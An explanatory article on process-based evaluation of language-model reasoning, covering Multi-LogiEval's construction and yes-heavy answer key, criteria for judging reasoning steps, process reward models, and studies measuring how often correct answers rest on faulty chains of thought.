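# Process-based evaluation of chain-of-thought reasoning: Multi-LogiEval, step-level verification and process reward models

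## What answer-only scoring measures and what step-by-step scoring adds

Most current language models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer problems in mathematics, logic or science. Process-based evaluation scores the steps in this reasoning, with or without scoring the final answer. The more common method, answer-only evaluation, ignores the chain of thought and uses a script to compare final answers with an answer key and count the matches.

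*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. Wei and colleagues got models to write one by putting a few worked examples before a new question. One question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example showed only the answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The largest models did much better on word problems with this method. Models well below about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them.

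A chain of thought has no natural division into steps, so researchers divide it by line, by numbered item or by single inference. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on a new line so that software could split the solutions.

For N problems, answer-only evaluation reports

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[model's answer = answer in the key],

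where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The chain of thought appears nowhere in the formula. A right answer can come from memory, from a spurious correlation or from a flawed chain whose errors happen to cancel, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, and the score is the same as for sound reasoning. Process-based evaluation needs a judgement on every step and then a rule for combining the judgements. A strict rule, which Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) use in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, passes a solution only if all its steps pass.

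### One problem, two chains

*Multi-LogiEval* (Patel, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of logic problems told as short stories. In one, Olivia is a wildlife photographer. If she shot in the golden hours, her photos would win awards. She shot in the golden hours or focused on rare wildlife, or both. Her latest photos won nothing. The question is whether she focused on rare wildlife.

Write p for "she shot in the golden hours", q for "her photos win awards" and r for "she focused on rare wildlife". The solution takes two standard rules of inference, which makes the reasoning depth 2:

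- Modus tollens: from "if p then q" and "not q", conclude "not p".
- Disjunctive syllogism: from "p or r" and "not p", conclude r.

A valid chain of thought applies them in that order:

1. Golden-hour shots would have won awards. Olivia's photos won none, so she did not shoot in the golden hours.
2. She shot in the golden hours or focused on rare wildlife. She did not do the former, so she focused on rare wildlife.

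The answer is yes. Here is another chain that ends in the same word:

1. Photos of rare wildlife never win awards.
2. Olivia's photos won no awards, so she must have focused on rare wildlife.

Nothing in the story supports the opening claim. Even if the claim were true, the inference would still be invalid. It affirms the consequent, since photos of other things can lose too. Answer-only scoring gives both chains full marks. Patel and colleagues instruct the model to write its reasoning steps before the "yes" or "no", but the accuracy they report depends only on that final answer.

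The yes/no format makes such coincidences easy. "Yes" is the correct answer to 1,126 of the benchmark's 1,552 questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 73%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that on open-ended mathematics problems, the answer and the reasoning were almost always either both correct or both wrong. When models had to pick the better of two replies, they frequently picked correctly but justified the choice with a flawed critique. This second task concerned human preferences rather than logic, so the result applies to Olivia only by analogy. But the explanation offered for the mathematics result, that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right answer when there are many possible solutions, is a general one.

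### Four combinations of answer and steps

| Answer | Steps | Example from the Olivia problem | Answer-only scoring | Process-based scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Modus tollens, then disjunctive syllogism; "yes" | Full marks | Every step passes |
| Right | Faulty | "Photos of rare wildlife never win"; "yes" | Full marks | Fault at step 1 |
| Wrong | Sound until the end | Both inferences correct, then a slip; "no" | Zero | Both inferences pass; fault in the last line |
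| Wrong | Faulty | "Losing does not rule out the golden hours, so wildlife remains unproven"; "no" | Zero | Fault at step 1 |

Answer-only and step-by-step scoring disagree most when a solution has the right answer but faulty steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) reported these errors separately from wrong answers. Their reason was that a teacher who wants to show pupils model-written solutions can easily discard those with wrong answers, but doing so doesn't remove bad solutions with right answers. The grading instructions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), on checking physics solutions, include the same warning.

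In deductive logic, valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so a fully sound chain can score zero only through a copying slip, a misread question or an error in the answer key. Uesato and colleagues count the final answer as the last step, so by their convention a wrong answer always means at least one wrong step, provided the key is right. In practice, some wrong answers follow mostly sound chains. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong-answer chains from the model LaMDA and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only an arithmetic slip, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. (Of 50 right-answer chains, two had reached the answer by coincidence.) Answer-only evaluation gives all 50 wrong answers a zero, although someone trying to repair the model would treat the near misses differently from the rest.

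The table relies on a single meaning of "sound", but which cell a chain belongs in depends on the criterion used. *TRACE* (2026) sorts cases by a similar grid but rates argumentative structure instead of factual correctness, so a hesitant, badly organised chain scores low even when its final answer is right.

### Criteria for judging a step

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria in use and sorted them into four.

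**Factuality** is whether reliable sources support the information in a step. The source is often the question itself. If a supplied document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 and the step gives 1789, the step fails. Other steps rely on background knowledge, and subtle common-sense claims of this kind are hard to check. A step claiming that wildlife photos never win awards fails on factuality.

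**Validity** is the absence of logical error. In mathematics and logic, this usually means a correct calculation or inference. For reasoning about texts, some researchers require that earlier steps entail the new one, while others require only that it not contradict them. The difference matters for Olivia because the bad chain contradicts nothing in the story. Its conclusion even follows from the story by the two rules the chain never applied, so a checker that compared each conclusion with the story would pass the second step. To catch the fault, the checker has to test whether a step follows from the premises and earlier steps it uses. Similarly, *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark that compares solutions with a reference derivation, has no numerical test that can detect a misstated rule behind a correct result.

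A literal-minded grader could object even to the good chain, because in the original wording Olivia only "was certain" that golden-hour shots would win. The benchmark's intended solution treats that claim as a premise.

**Coherence** is whether earlier steps have supplied what a step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains where 42 came from. If the good chain had started with its second step, it would have relied on "she did not shoot in the golden hours" before establishing it. Lee and Hockenmaier regard this criterion as the most subjective. In their example, one group of annotators marked the statement that a part of something is present in that thing as a necessary step, and another group marked it as unnecessary. Do and colleagues instead call a step coherent if it follows logically from the preceding steps, which is close to what the survey calls validity,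 so "coherence" scores from different papers may not be comparable.

**Utility** is whether a step helps to reach the right final answer. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if the solution continues 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Researchers can also estimate utility by having a model continue from the step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This method is appealing largely because it needs only an answer key. But a useful step can still be invalid. For example, a solution that continues from the false claim about wildlife photos is likely to reach the right answer, "yes".

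One step can fail several of these criteria at once, and a failure makes the later steps harder to judge. If step 3 follows logically from a false step 2, it is unclear whether step 3 should count as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling the whole chain up to each point instead of the step alone. Once the chain contains an error, every longer version of it does too, so the task is to find the first error. Uesato and colleagues likewise had annotators mark the first major mistake, which they defined as incorrect information or a step that one would have to undo to reach the solution. That definition mixes factuality and validity with utility.

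None of the four criteria shows whether the chain of thought had anything to do with the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "faithful" for a chain that reflects the information the model relied on. A chain can be valid but unfaithful, as when a model prints "yes" without using the textbook derivation it attaches. It can also be faithful but invalid, as when the model really does depend on the invented rule about wildlife photos. They propose testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. A grader who only reads the chain cannot run this test, and *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions that a written rationale may be only weakly connected to the decision behind the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier use the term differently, applying "unfaithful reasoning" to invalid steps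 that still lead to the right answer.

### Verifiers

A verifier is any model or program that judges whether a solution or a step is correct. A script that compares answers with a key is a verifier, and it is very reliable within its limits. Most of the research concerns language models used as verifiers, because they can also judge solutions that have no answer key.

Developers train an outcome reward model (ORM) to give a whole solution one score, which predicts whether its final answer is correct. The model's input includes the chain of thought, so "outcome" refers to the training labels, not the input. The bad Olivia chain would be labeled correct in the training set, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that checking final answers mislabels such solutions.

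A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on human judgements of each step, and they multiply the step scores to get the probability that the solution has no errors. A solution with step scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 gets about 0.17, and the low third score suggests that the error is probably in the third step.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or further trained to assess another model's output. Lee and Hockenmaier call such models critics. A written-critique verifier is a judge that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. It takes more time and computation than a reward model that outputs only numbers, but it provides an explanation that a person can check.

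### Why the answer key remains the default

Nwadike and colleagues observe that companies still present progress in reasoning as answer accuracy in their model announcements and technical reports. Cost explains much of this. A script can check the answers to the competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used, but they found no simple way to automate step labels and used human labellers. Do and colleagues recruited six specialists in mathematics education to label 200 solutions, with three specialists labelling each one. Uesato and colleagues confined their study to one dataset because recruiting qualified annotators was expensive. They then lost about a fifth of the labels they had paid for when they removed unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems.

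Answer scores are also hard to dispute. Patel and colleagues chose yes/no questions so that they could compare models directly by accuracy, which they thought would be harder with open-ended answers. However, exact matching penalises correct answers in an unexpected form, as Cai and colleagues point out. Audits of well-known benchmarks have also found ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and correcting them sometimes changed how models ranked. Still, once someone corrects a key, everyone can rerun the script and get the same result, which isn't possible when people disagree over whether a step needed to be stated.

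*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* treats final-answer accuracy as a fundamental indicator of whether a system can do a task, and it may be enough for a user who needs only the final number. It is less useful to a developer because a reward based on the final answer doesn't show which step caused the success or failure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Accuracy also distinguishes models less well as they improve. In *EngTrace*, the strongest models had nearly the same final-answer accuracy, but their derivations still differed in how closely they followed the reference solution and how often the checker flagged their arithmetic.

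## How often a correct answer comes with faulty reasoning

Researchers usually compute a false positive rate, which *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of correct answers whose solutions contain faulty reasoning. Rates range from about 1% to 97%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers define an error and which solutions they read.

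### A count on hard physics questions

The most detailed count comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a September 2026 study by a team based mostly at Durham University. The team selected physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions on which leading models still made many mistakes. It left out multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer. Three leading models of the time (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each wrote numbered solutions to the remaining 79 questions, producing 237 solutions with no planted errors.

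The final answer was wrong in 83 of the 237 reasoning chains and correct in 154. Of the correct ones, 130 had no errors in their steps and 24, or about 16%, had at least one.

For this figure, a step is an error if it asserts something false about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's earlier steps, even if the model later corrects the claim or never uses it. For example, if a body is dropped from height R in a problem and step 2 gives the height as 2R, the first error is at step 2, even if a separate mistake at step 7 determines the final number. Leaving out a derivation is not an error, and neither is trying an approach and abandoning it, unless the attempt includes a false claim.

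The researchers then sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution:

- Eight were in exploratory passages, or the model repaired them before its conclusion. In a problem about quantum channels, a model claimed that a certain matrix had rank one, calculated several steps later that the rank was d, and finished with the correct bound.
- Seven were side claims that the answer did not need. One model misdescribed the phase of a wave passing through a slab, but the question asked only for the amplitude.
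- Seven were numerical or algebraic errors that left the result unchanged. One model introduced the same wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, into two parts of a calculation. Multiplying the parts together made it disappear.
- Two left the answer without a valid argument.

One of the last two concerned the effect of a mute on a violin's bridge. The question asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model argued that an amplitude goes down, which was the wrong quantity, but the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency, so the answer was correct. In the other, the model had to count the values in a spectrum that lie below 14. It wrongly inferred that the values come in identical pairs. Two values it took to be equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

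Leaving out some of these categories changes the rate by more than a factor of ten:

| What counts as faulty reasoning | Solutions | Share of the 154 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any false claim | 24 | 15.6% |
| As above, without repaired or exploratory errors | 16 | 10.4% |
| As above, without side claims | 9 | 5.8% |
| Only failures that leave the answer without a valid argument | 2 | 1.3% |

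The relevant row depends on the purpose. The teacher Uesato and colleagues had in mind would want none of the 24, while someone who wants to know whether the model had a real argument for its answer would look at the last row. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers present them only as illustrations. How abandoned errors are treated probably matters elsewhere too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in long reasoning traces depend on one another, found that models do not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer.

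The labels are uncertain. Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all of them and defended its labels in a debate with GPT-5.5. On the solutions that both had labelled, the physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% on whether there was an error. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, against about 15% by chance. Agreement among people was similar. In a pilot where six annotators scored the same 18 solutions, pairs agreed 93% of the time on the answer, 86% on whether there was an error and 43% on the exact step. They disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, which belongs to the largest of the four categories.

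The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. These decisions determined a label in 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 behind the 16% figure, so that figure depends partly on one person's judgement. It may also be too low, because the people and models who set the labels had access to the reference answer, which could have made subtle errors easier to miss when the answer was right.

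### What other studies count as an error

Wang, Yang and colleagues gave their annotators nearly the opposite rule. Annotators were to mark a solution to a mathematics problem as faulty if it skipped essential steps, but they could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. A solution that states the right result without deriving it would fail this test but could pass the Durham one, while the solution with the misdescribed wave would probably pass this test and fail Durham's. Under their rule, they found false positives across all the models, datasets and sampling methods they examined. Other researchers have since classified these flaws by type, as in the expert-checked taxonomy of *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025).

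In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had ten models answer questions using only supplied passages. Human annotators then labelled every step in 437 of the resulting reasoning chains. They marked a step as "unfaithful" if it contradicted the passages or made a claim that the passages did not support, so even a true statement could be an error. "Unfaithful" here does not refer to whether the step reflects the model's actual computation. Two annotators labelled each chain independently, and another person settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed closely on whether a step was faulty, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

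For one question, the model had to name the main international airport in the city where a footballer's club is based. It recalled that the club's home, Bromma, is a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. The annotators marked the recalled fact as an error because no passage contained it, though it would not be an error under the Durham rule.

Another question used the principle that it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. Wilton had called a bicycle sound and sold it with bad brakes, but he knew very little about its condition. The model's first step treated the sale as fraud. Its second step took into account that Wilton had not known about the defect, and the model then chose the right option. The annotators marked the first step as an error. The Durham team would also have counted it as an error, but as one that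 was later repaired.

Pham and colleagues report that 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. The corresponding figure for the physics solutions is 24 of 107, or 22%. These figures are shares of faulty chains, whereas a false positive rate is the share of correct answers that come with faulty reasoning. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose half of the faulty chains reach the right answer. If 40 of 100 chains are faulty and 50 of the 60 sound ones end correctly, the false positive rate is 20 out of 70, or 29%. If only 10 chains are faulty and 80 of the 90 sound ones end correctly, the rate is 5 out of 85, or 6%.

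The 49.5% also comes from an unusual sample. To make the test set difficult, Pham and colleagues picked chains whose labels three language models had disagreed on. This made the set less likely to include errors that all three could easily spot, and such errors might lead to wrong answers more often.

Multiple-choice guessing does not seem to be the main reason the figure is high. The share was 47.3% on multiple-choice logic questions and 51.6% on questions that required the model to connect facts from several passages and write its own answer. On the second kind, the most common error was a claim the text did not support. Some of these claims were invented, but others were true facts, like the one about Bromma, which help a model reach the right answer.

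### Lucky answers and selected samples

The task and the model's ability matter as well as the definition. Suppose that a model solves a share s of problems soundly, and that on the rest it reaches the right answer by a faulty route with probability c. Then

false positive rate = (1 − s)c / (s + (1 − s)c).

This is a simplification, since both quantities vary from problem to problem, but it explains some puzzling results. If a model can't solve a problem soundly, s is zero and every correct answer is a false positive, however small c is. If it solves nearly every problem soundly, false positives are rare even when the answer is easy to guess.

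The 97% figure comes from a sample in which s was close to zero. Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, trained a small model on mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers, and compared it with three other small models. Each model produced 4,096 solutions to every problem from three years of the AIME, an American competition. Deng then collected the 239 solutions with correct answers to problems that the trained model had solved and at least one other model had not, or the reverse. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, graded them blind and independently. They agreed on 228, and a further review settled the other 11. The argument depended on a flaw in 231 solutions (96.7%), and the other 8 were valid or nearly so.

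AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,096 random guesses would hit the right one about four times. On one problem in the sample, the trained model got the right answer, 735, six times. In the solution Deng prints, the model assumed that x³ and x always leave the same remainder when divided by 27, which is false for x = 2. It then calculated 27 × 545 as 14,735 and kept the last three digits. The true product is 14,715, so the model reached the right answer only because it made an arithmetic mistake as well as using a false rule.

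However, some faulty arguments evidently lead to the right number repeatedly, not just through random guessing. On another problem, the trained model was right 74 times, far more often than chance would allow, and the judges still found a serious flaw in 69 of those solutions. The 96.7% applies to rare successes on problems that some of these models never solved, and the rate for all their correct answers could be much lower.

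*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) shows the effect of selection within a single benchmark. It reports a hand-checked false positive rate of about 8% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The rate was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest. The researchers also estimated a rate of 30% on problems where only one of 256 sampled solutions had the right answer and the most common answer was wrong. The pass@k metric gives full credit for such problems because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts has the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues found pass@k more susceptible to false positives than their other metrics.

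A model is more likely to reach the correct answer despite faulty reasoning when the answer is easy to guess. *ReasoningFlow* points out that on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, a model that writes down the wrong structure for a molecule is still much more likely to answer correctly than one that makes a mistake on an AIME problem.

But multiple choice and answer-only training do not always produce faulty chains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained a model with four billion parameters on artificial logic problems that list facts and rules and ask which of four statements follows. The reward depended only on the final choice and the answer format. Each of the three wrong statements also has an apparent proof, but the generator has removed or altered one fact or rule at a random place in it, so superficial clues are of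 little help to a model.

To audit the reasoning, the researchers sampled 2,000 solutions, four for each of 500 new problems, and kept the 1,768 with the right answer. A program extracted every plain assertion, such as "Alice is a mammal", and a theorem prover checked whether it followed from the given facts and rules. The average solution contained 50.5 assertions, and 94.6% of all assertions followed. The model explicitly derived the statement it chose in 96.5% of the solutions, and that statement followed from assertions the model had already made in 89.4% of the solutions. The remaining 10.6% is an upper limit on unsupported answers, because the check also rejects valid arguments by elimination and arguments that skip steps.

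The formula suggests why the rate is low. If the model reached 88% accuracy by solving some problems soundly and guessing at random among the four options on the rest, lucky guesses would make up only about 4% of its correct answers.

A stricter rule, which fails a chain for a single bad step, might reject a large share of the correct solutions in the same audit. If 5.4% of 50.5 assertions do not follow, the average correct solution contains between two and three unsupported assertions. A comparison model, which the researchers trained directly on correct proofs, did better on every measure. Its correct solutions averaged 6.6 assertions, and 98.2% of its assertions followed, so the typical solution would have no bad step. However, that model became much worse at ordinary mathematics and science questions. The audit did not cover the original model before training, so it shows that a model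 trained with answer-only rewards can produce mostly valid reasoning, but not that the rewards improved its reasoning.

### Checkers that rely on the final answer

Reading chains by hand is slow. The second part of *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests whether language models can count the faulty ones instead. Eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5, checked the 237 solutions. Each had to report whether a solution contained an error and, if so, which step contained the first one. In the blind condition, the checker received only the problem and the solution. In the certified condition, it also received the reference answer, a statement that this answer was correct, and a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer after a false step.

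The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty solutions that the checker flags and the share of clean solutions that it passes. A checker that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 in the blind condition to 0.796 in the certified one. It was 0.712 in an intermediate condition, in which the prompt described the answer as unverified.

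Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that the checkers flagged rose by 0.299. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, the share flagged fell from about 0.52 to 0.44. This fall may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), but there is no sign of a gain. A possible explanation is that the checker can infer an error without reading the steps when the final answer differs from the certified one, but gets no such help when the two match.

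The overall score can be misleading. A script that ignored the steps and flagged every wrong answer would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions, or 0.776, and pass all 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy would be (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888, well above the checkers' average, although it would miss all 24 faulty solutions with right answers and could never locate an error. With the certified answer, the checkers improved more modestly at naming the right step, from 26% of faulty solutions to 38%.

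These comparisons involve different solutions, so the researchers ran a further test in which they changed only the certified answer. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the checkers that the wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true certificate and 0.389 lower than in the blind condition, so the checkers did worse with a false certificate than with no answer. In 177 cases, a checker had earlier identified the exact faulty step without help. The checkers later passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one.

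The researchers also did the reverse with 50 clean solutions, certifying a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The flagging rate rose by 0.580. In 83% of the new cases, the checker blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of the conclusion, criticizing specific reasoning that the annotators had found sound. Stronger checkers were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when blind but only 19% when the certificate matched their conclusions.

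A checker can reasonably give weight to an answer it has been told is correct, but its score then mixes checking the steps with comparing conclusions. Benchmarks can also label wrong answers as correct by accident. The Durham team closely reviewed 99 questions and judged 16 of the benchmark's own reference answers to be wrong or physically defective. If a model reproduced one of those answers, an ordinary checker would be told that a faulty answer was correct, as in the experiment.

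Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, found a similar weakness in a published metric. CoT-Pass@k works like pass@k but counts a correct solution only if a language-model judge also approves its reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer intact. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning and reattaching the answer, which is harder to excuse as a typing slip, also made little difference. Two of the judges rejected many solutions only when the final answer was wrong, and the third, which is the judge the metric specifies, accepted most solutions even then.

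This makes scores from such judges hard to interpret. The average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. The smaller gap could mean that newer models seldom reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, but it could also mean that the judge accepts almost any chain with a correct answer.

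## Multi-LogiEval: how it is built and what it scores

Researchers who build a logic problem from known rules of inference know the correct reasoning steps as well as the answer. Checking the steps should therefore be easier than in physics, where annotators have to work out whether each claim is true. Patel and colleagues built every problem in Multi-LogiEval this way, but their main score uses only the answer.

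### Rules from three kinds of logic

Multi-LogiEval extends *LogicBench* (Parmar, Patel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark by largely the same team. LogicBench tested 25 inference rules and reasoning patterns with yes/no and four-option questions. Each problem needed only one inference, but models of the time still struggled, especially with negations. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) points out that LogicBench supplies a problem and a final answer but no intermediate steps. Multi-LogiEval adds eight rules, for a total of 33, and chains rules together.

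Twelve of the 33 rules belong to propositional logic, which treats whole statements as units and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Both rules in the Olivia problem are propositional.

Another 13 rules belong to first-order logic, which also deals with objects, their properties, and the words "all" and "some". For example, if all kings are greedy and Sam is a king, then Sam is greedy. Eleven of the 13 are propositional rules rewritten for a general statement and a named individual. The rules have at most one variable, so they leave out relations between several objects, which account for much of the difficulty of first-order logic. Patel and colleagues tested seven such rules separately with 70 single-step questions, on which three models scored between 80% and 90%.

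Both of these logics are monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never cancel one. Everyday reasoning is often non-monotonic. If heavy blocks are normally on the table, A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table, it is reasonable to conclude that B is on the table. Anyone who then learns that B is not there either will drop that conclusion. Non-monotonic logic formalises such default conclusions. The remaining eight patterns come from a list of test problems that Vladimir Lifschitz compiled in 1989.

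Some of these patterns depend on conventions that ordinary readers may not share. In one, the premises are that heavy blocks are normally on the table and that at least one heavy block is not. The pattern assumes as few exceptions as possible, so the expected conclusion is that exactly one heavy block is not on the table, and a reader who objects that there could be two gets the question wrong.

### A five-step problem in symbols

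To make longer problems, Patel and colleagues took one rule, looked for another that could use its conclusion as a premise, and repeated the process. The reasoning depth is generally the number of rules in the chain. More than 39 million five-rule sequences are possible, but the team chose 71 chains of two to five rules: 27 propositional chains, the same 27 in first-order form, and 17 that combine non-monotonic patterns with classical rules. They left out rules that could extend a chain forever without making progress, such as the step from p to "p or q".

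One depth-5 story is about Jessica, who wants to run a marathon. In the symbols below, → means "if … then", ∨ means "or" (possibly both) and ¬ means "not".

- P → Q: if she trains consistently, her endurance improves.
- Q → R: if her endurance improves, she completes the marathon.
- P ∨ S: she trains consistently or eats nutritious food.
- S → T: if she eats nutritious food, she has steadier energy.
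- T → U: if she has steadier energy, she trains harder without injury.

The question adds one more premise, ¬R (she does not complete the marathon), and asks whether U is true. The intended solution has five steps:

1. Hypothetical syllogism: from P → Q and Q → R, conclude P → R. If she trains consistently, she completes the marathon.
2. Modus tollens: from P → R and ¬R, conclude ¬P. She did not train consistently.
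3. Disjunctive syllogism: from P ∨ S and ¬P, conclude S. She ate nutritious food.
4. Modus ponens: from S → T and S, conclude T. She had steadier energy.
5. Modus ponens: from T → U and T, conclude U. She trained harder without injury, so the answer is "yes".

Depth is the number of steps in this intended solution, not in what a model writes, and there is sometimes a shorter route to the answer. The story about Jessica states that nutritious food gave her steadier energy and that she found she could train harder without injury. A reader can answer "yes" from those two sentences and skip the first three steps. The other two depth-5 chains each include a commutation step, which only turns "p or q" into "q or p". One depth-4 chain starts from "if P, then both Q and R" and the fact that R is false. Two inferences are enough to rule out P, but the intended solution takes four.

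### Writing and checking the stories

Anthropic's Claude 2 turned the classical-logic chains into stories. Its prompt contained the rules in symbolic form, five worked examples and an instruction to cover varied subjects such as education and finance. Four authors then checked the output, one per problem. In 14.3% of problems, the premises did not lead to the intended conclusion. Another 3.7% revealed the conclusion, and 3.7% nearly repeated other problems. The authors corrected these faults by hand. A third of the depth-4 problems needed some correction.

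The final set has 1,552 problems: 525 propositional, 535 first-order and 492 non-monotonic. Some problems are still loosely worded, as the marathon story shows. Three graduate students answered a sample of 75 problems and matched the answer key about 76% of the time at depth 1 and 64% to 67% at every greater depth. Their errors may come from bad reasoning or from reading the stories differently than the authors did, and we can't tell which from the scores.

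### The 2024 results

The metric is accuracy, the share of yes/no answers that match the key. Patel and colleagues argue that accuracy reflects reasoning ability, because the answer states whether the conclusion follows from the story. They tested the April 2024 versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT and Gemini-Pro, and three smaller models with downloadable weights. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no worked examples. The accuracy figures below are percentages averaged over all six models.

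| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | 85.4 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 55.8 | 43.0 |
| First-order | 83.2 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 51.4 | 33.0 |
| Non-monotonic | 35.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mean of the three logics | 68.1 | 53.9 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 43.9 |
| Published random baseline | 86.6 | 67.4 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
| Number of problems | 410 | 442 | 310 | 280 | 110 |

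Patel and colleagues report that average accuracy fell from about 68% at depth 1 to about 43% at depth 5. Over the same range, accuracy roughly halved on propositional problems and fell even further on first-order ones, but rose by 20 percentage points on non-monotonic ones.

The depth-5 figures are also based on few problems, with 45 for each classical logic and 20 for non-monotonic logic. For a model with a true accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±15 points on 45 problems and ±22 points on 20. GPT-4 scored 66.7% on the propositional problems at depth 5 and Gemini scored 60.0%, a difference of three answers. The uncertainty is probably larger than these margins, since the 45 problems come from three chains and all 20 non-monotonic problems come from one.

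### An answer key that is mostly "yes"

Always answering "yes" would score 72.6% on the whole benchmark. GPT-4, the best of the six models, answered only about two thirds of the problems correctly.

Patel and colleagues published a random baseline for each depth, using the formula

expected accuracy = p(yes)² + p(no)².

This is the expected score of a guesser who answers "yes" as often as it appears in the answer key. The models' mean accuracy was below the published baseline at every depth except 3. But the baseline for depth 2 is probably too high. The five baselines together imply about 1,226 "yes" answers, 100 more than the benchmark contains. At depth 2, three of the seven classical chains and half of the non-monotonic ones end in "no", which would put the baseline near 50%, slightly below the models' mean.

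The imbalance is greatest on the classical problems at depth 5, where all three chains end in "yes". Always answering "yes" would score 100% on these 90 problems, and flipping a coin would score about 50%. The six models averaged 43% on the propositional problems and 33% on the first-order ones. Orca-2-13B got 3 of the 45 first-order problems right, which means it answered "no" or gave no usable answer on the other 42.

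A model that loses track of a long argument may well answer that the conclusion does not follow. If so, the fall in accuracy partly reflects difficulty with long chains, but it also depends on how each model answers when unsure. No problems at that depth have the answer "no", so the two effects can't be separated. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average on depth-5 propositional problems from 43.0% to 70.7%, and Orca's score from 15.6% to 68.9%. The examples may have helped the models reason, or made them more likely to answer "yes".

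The rise in non-monotonic accuracy has a similar problem. Patel and colleagues suggest that the classical rules they added at greater depths gave the models extra evidence and context, but the mix of "yes" and "no" answers also changes. The published baseline implies that only about 30 of the 410 answers at depth 1 are "no", so at least 130 of the 160 non-monotonic answers are "yes". The 35.6% accuracy there means that the models mostly did not draw the default conclusion. From depth 3, the non-monotonic questions come in opposite pairs, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", so guessing scores 50%, close to the models' averages of 51.7%, 51.7% and 55.8%.

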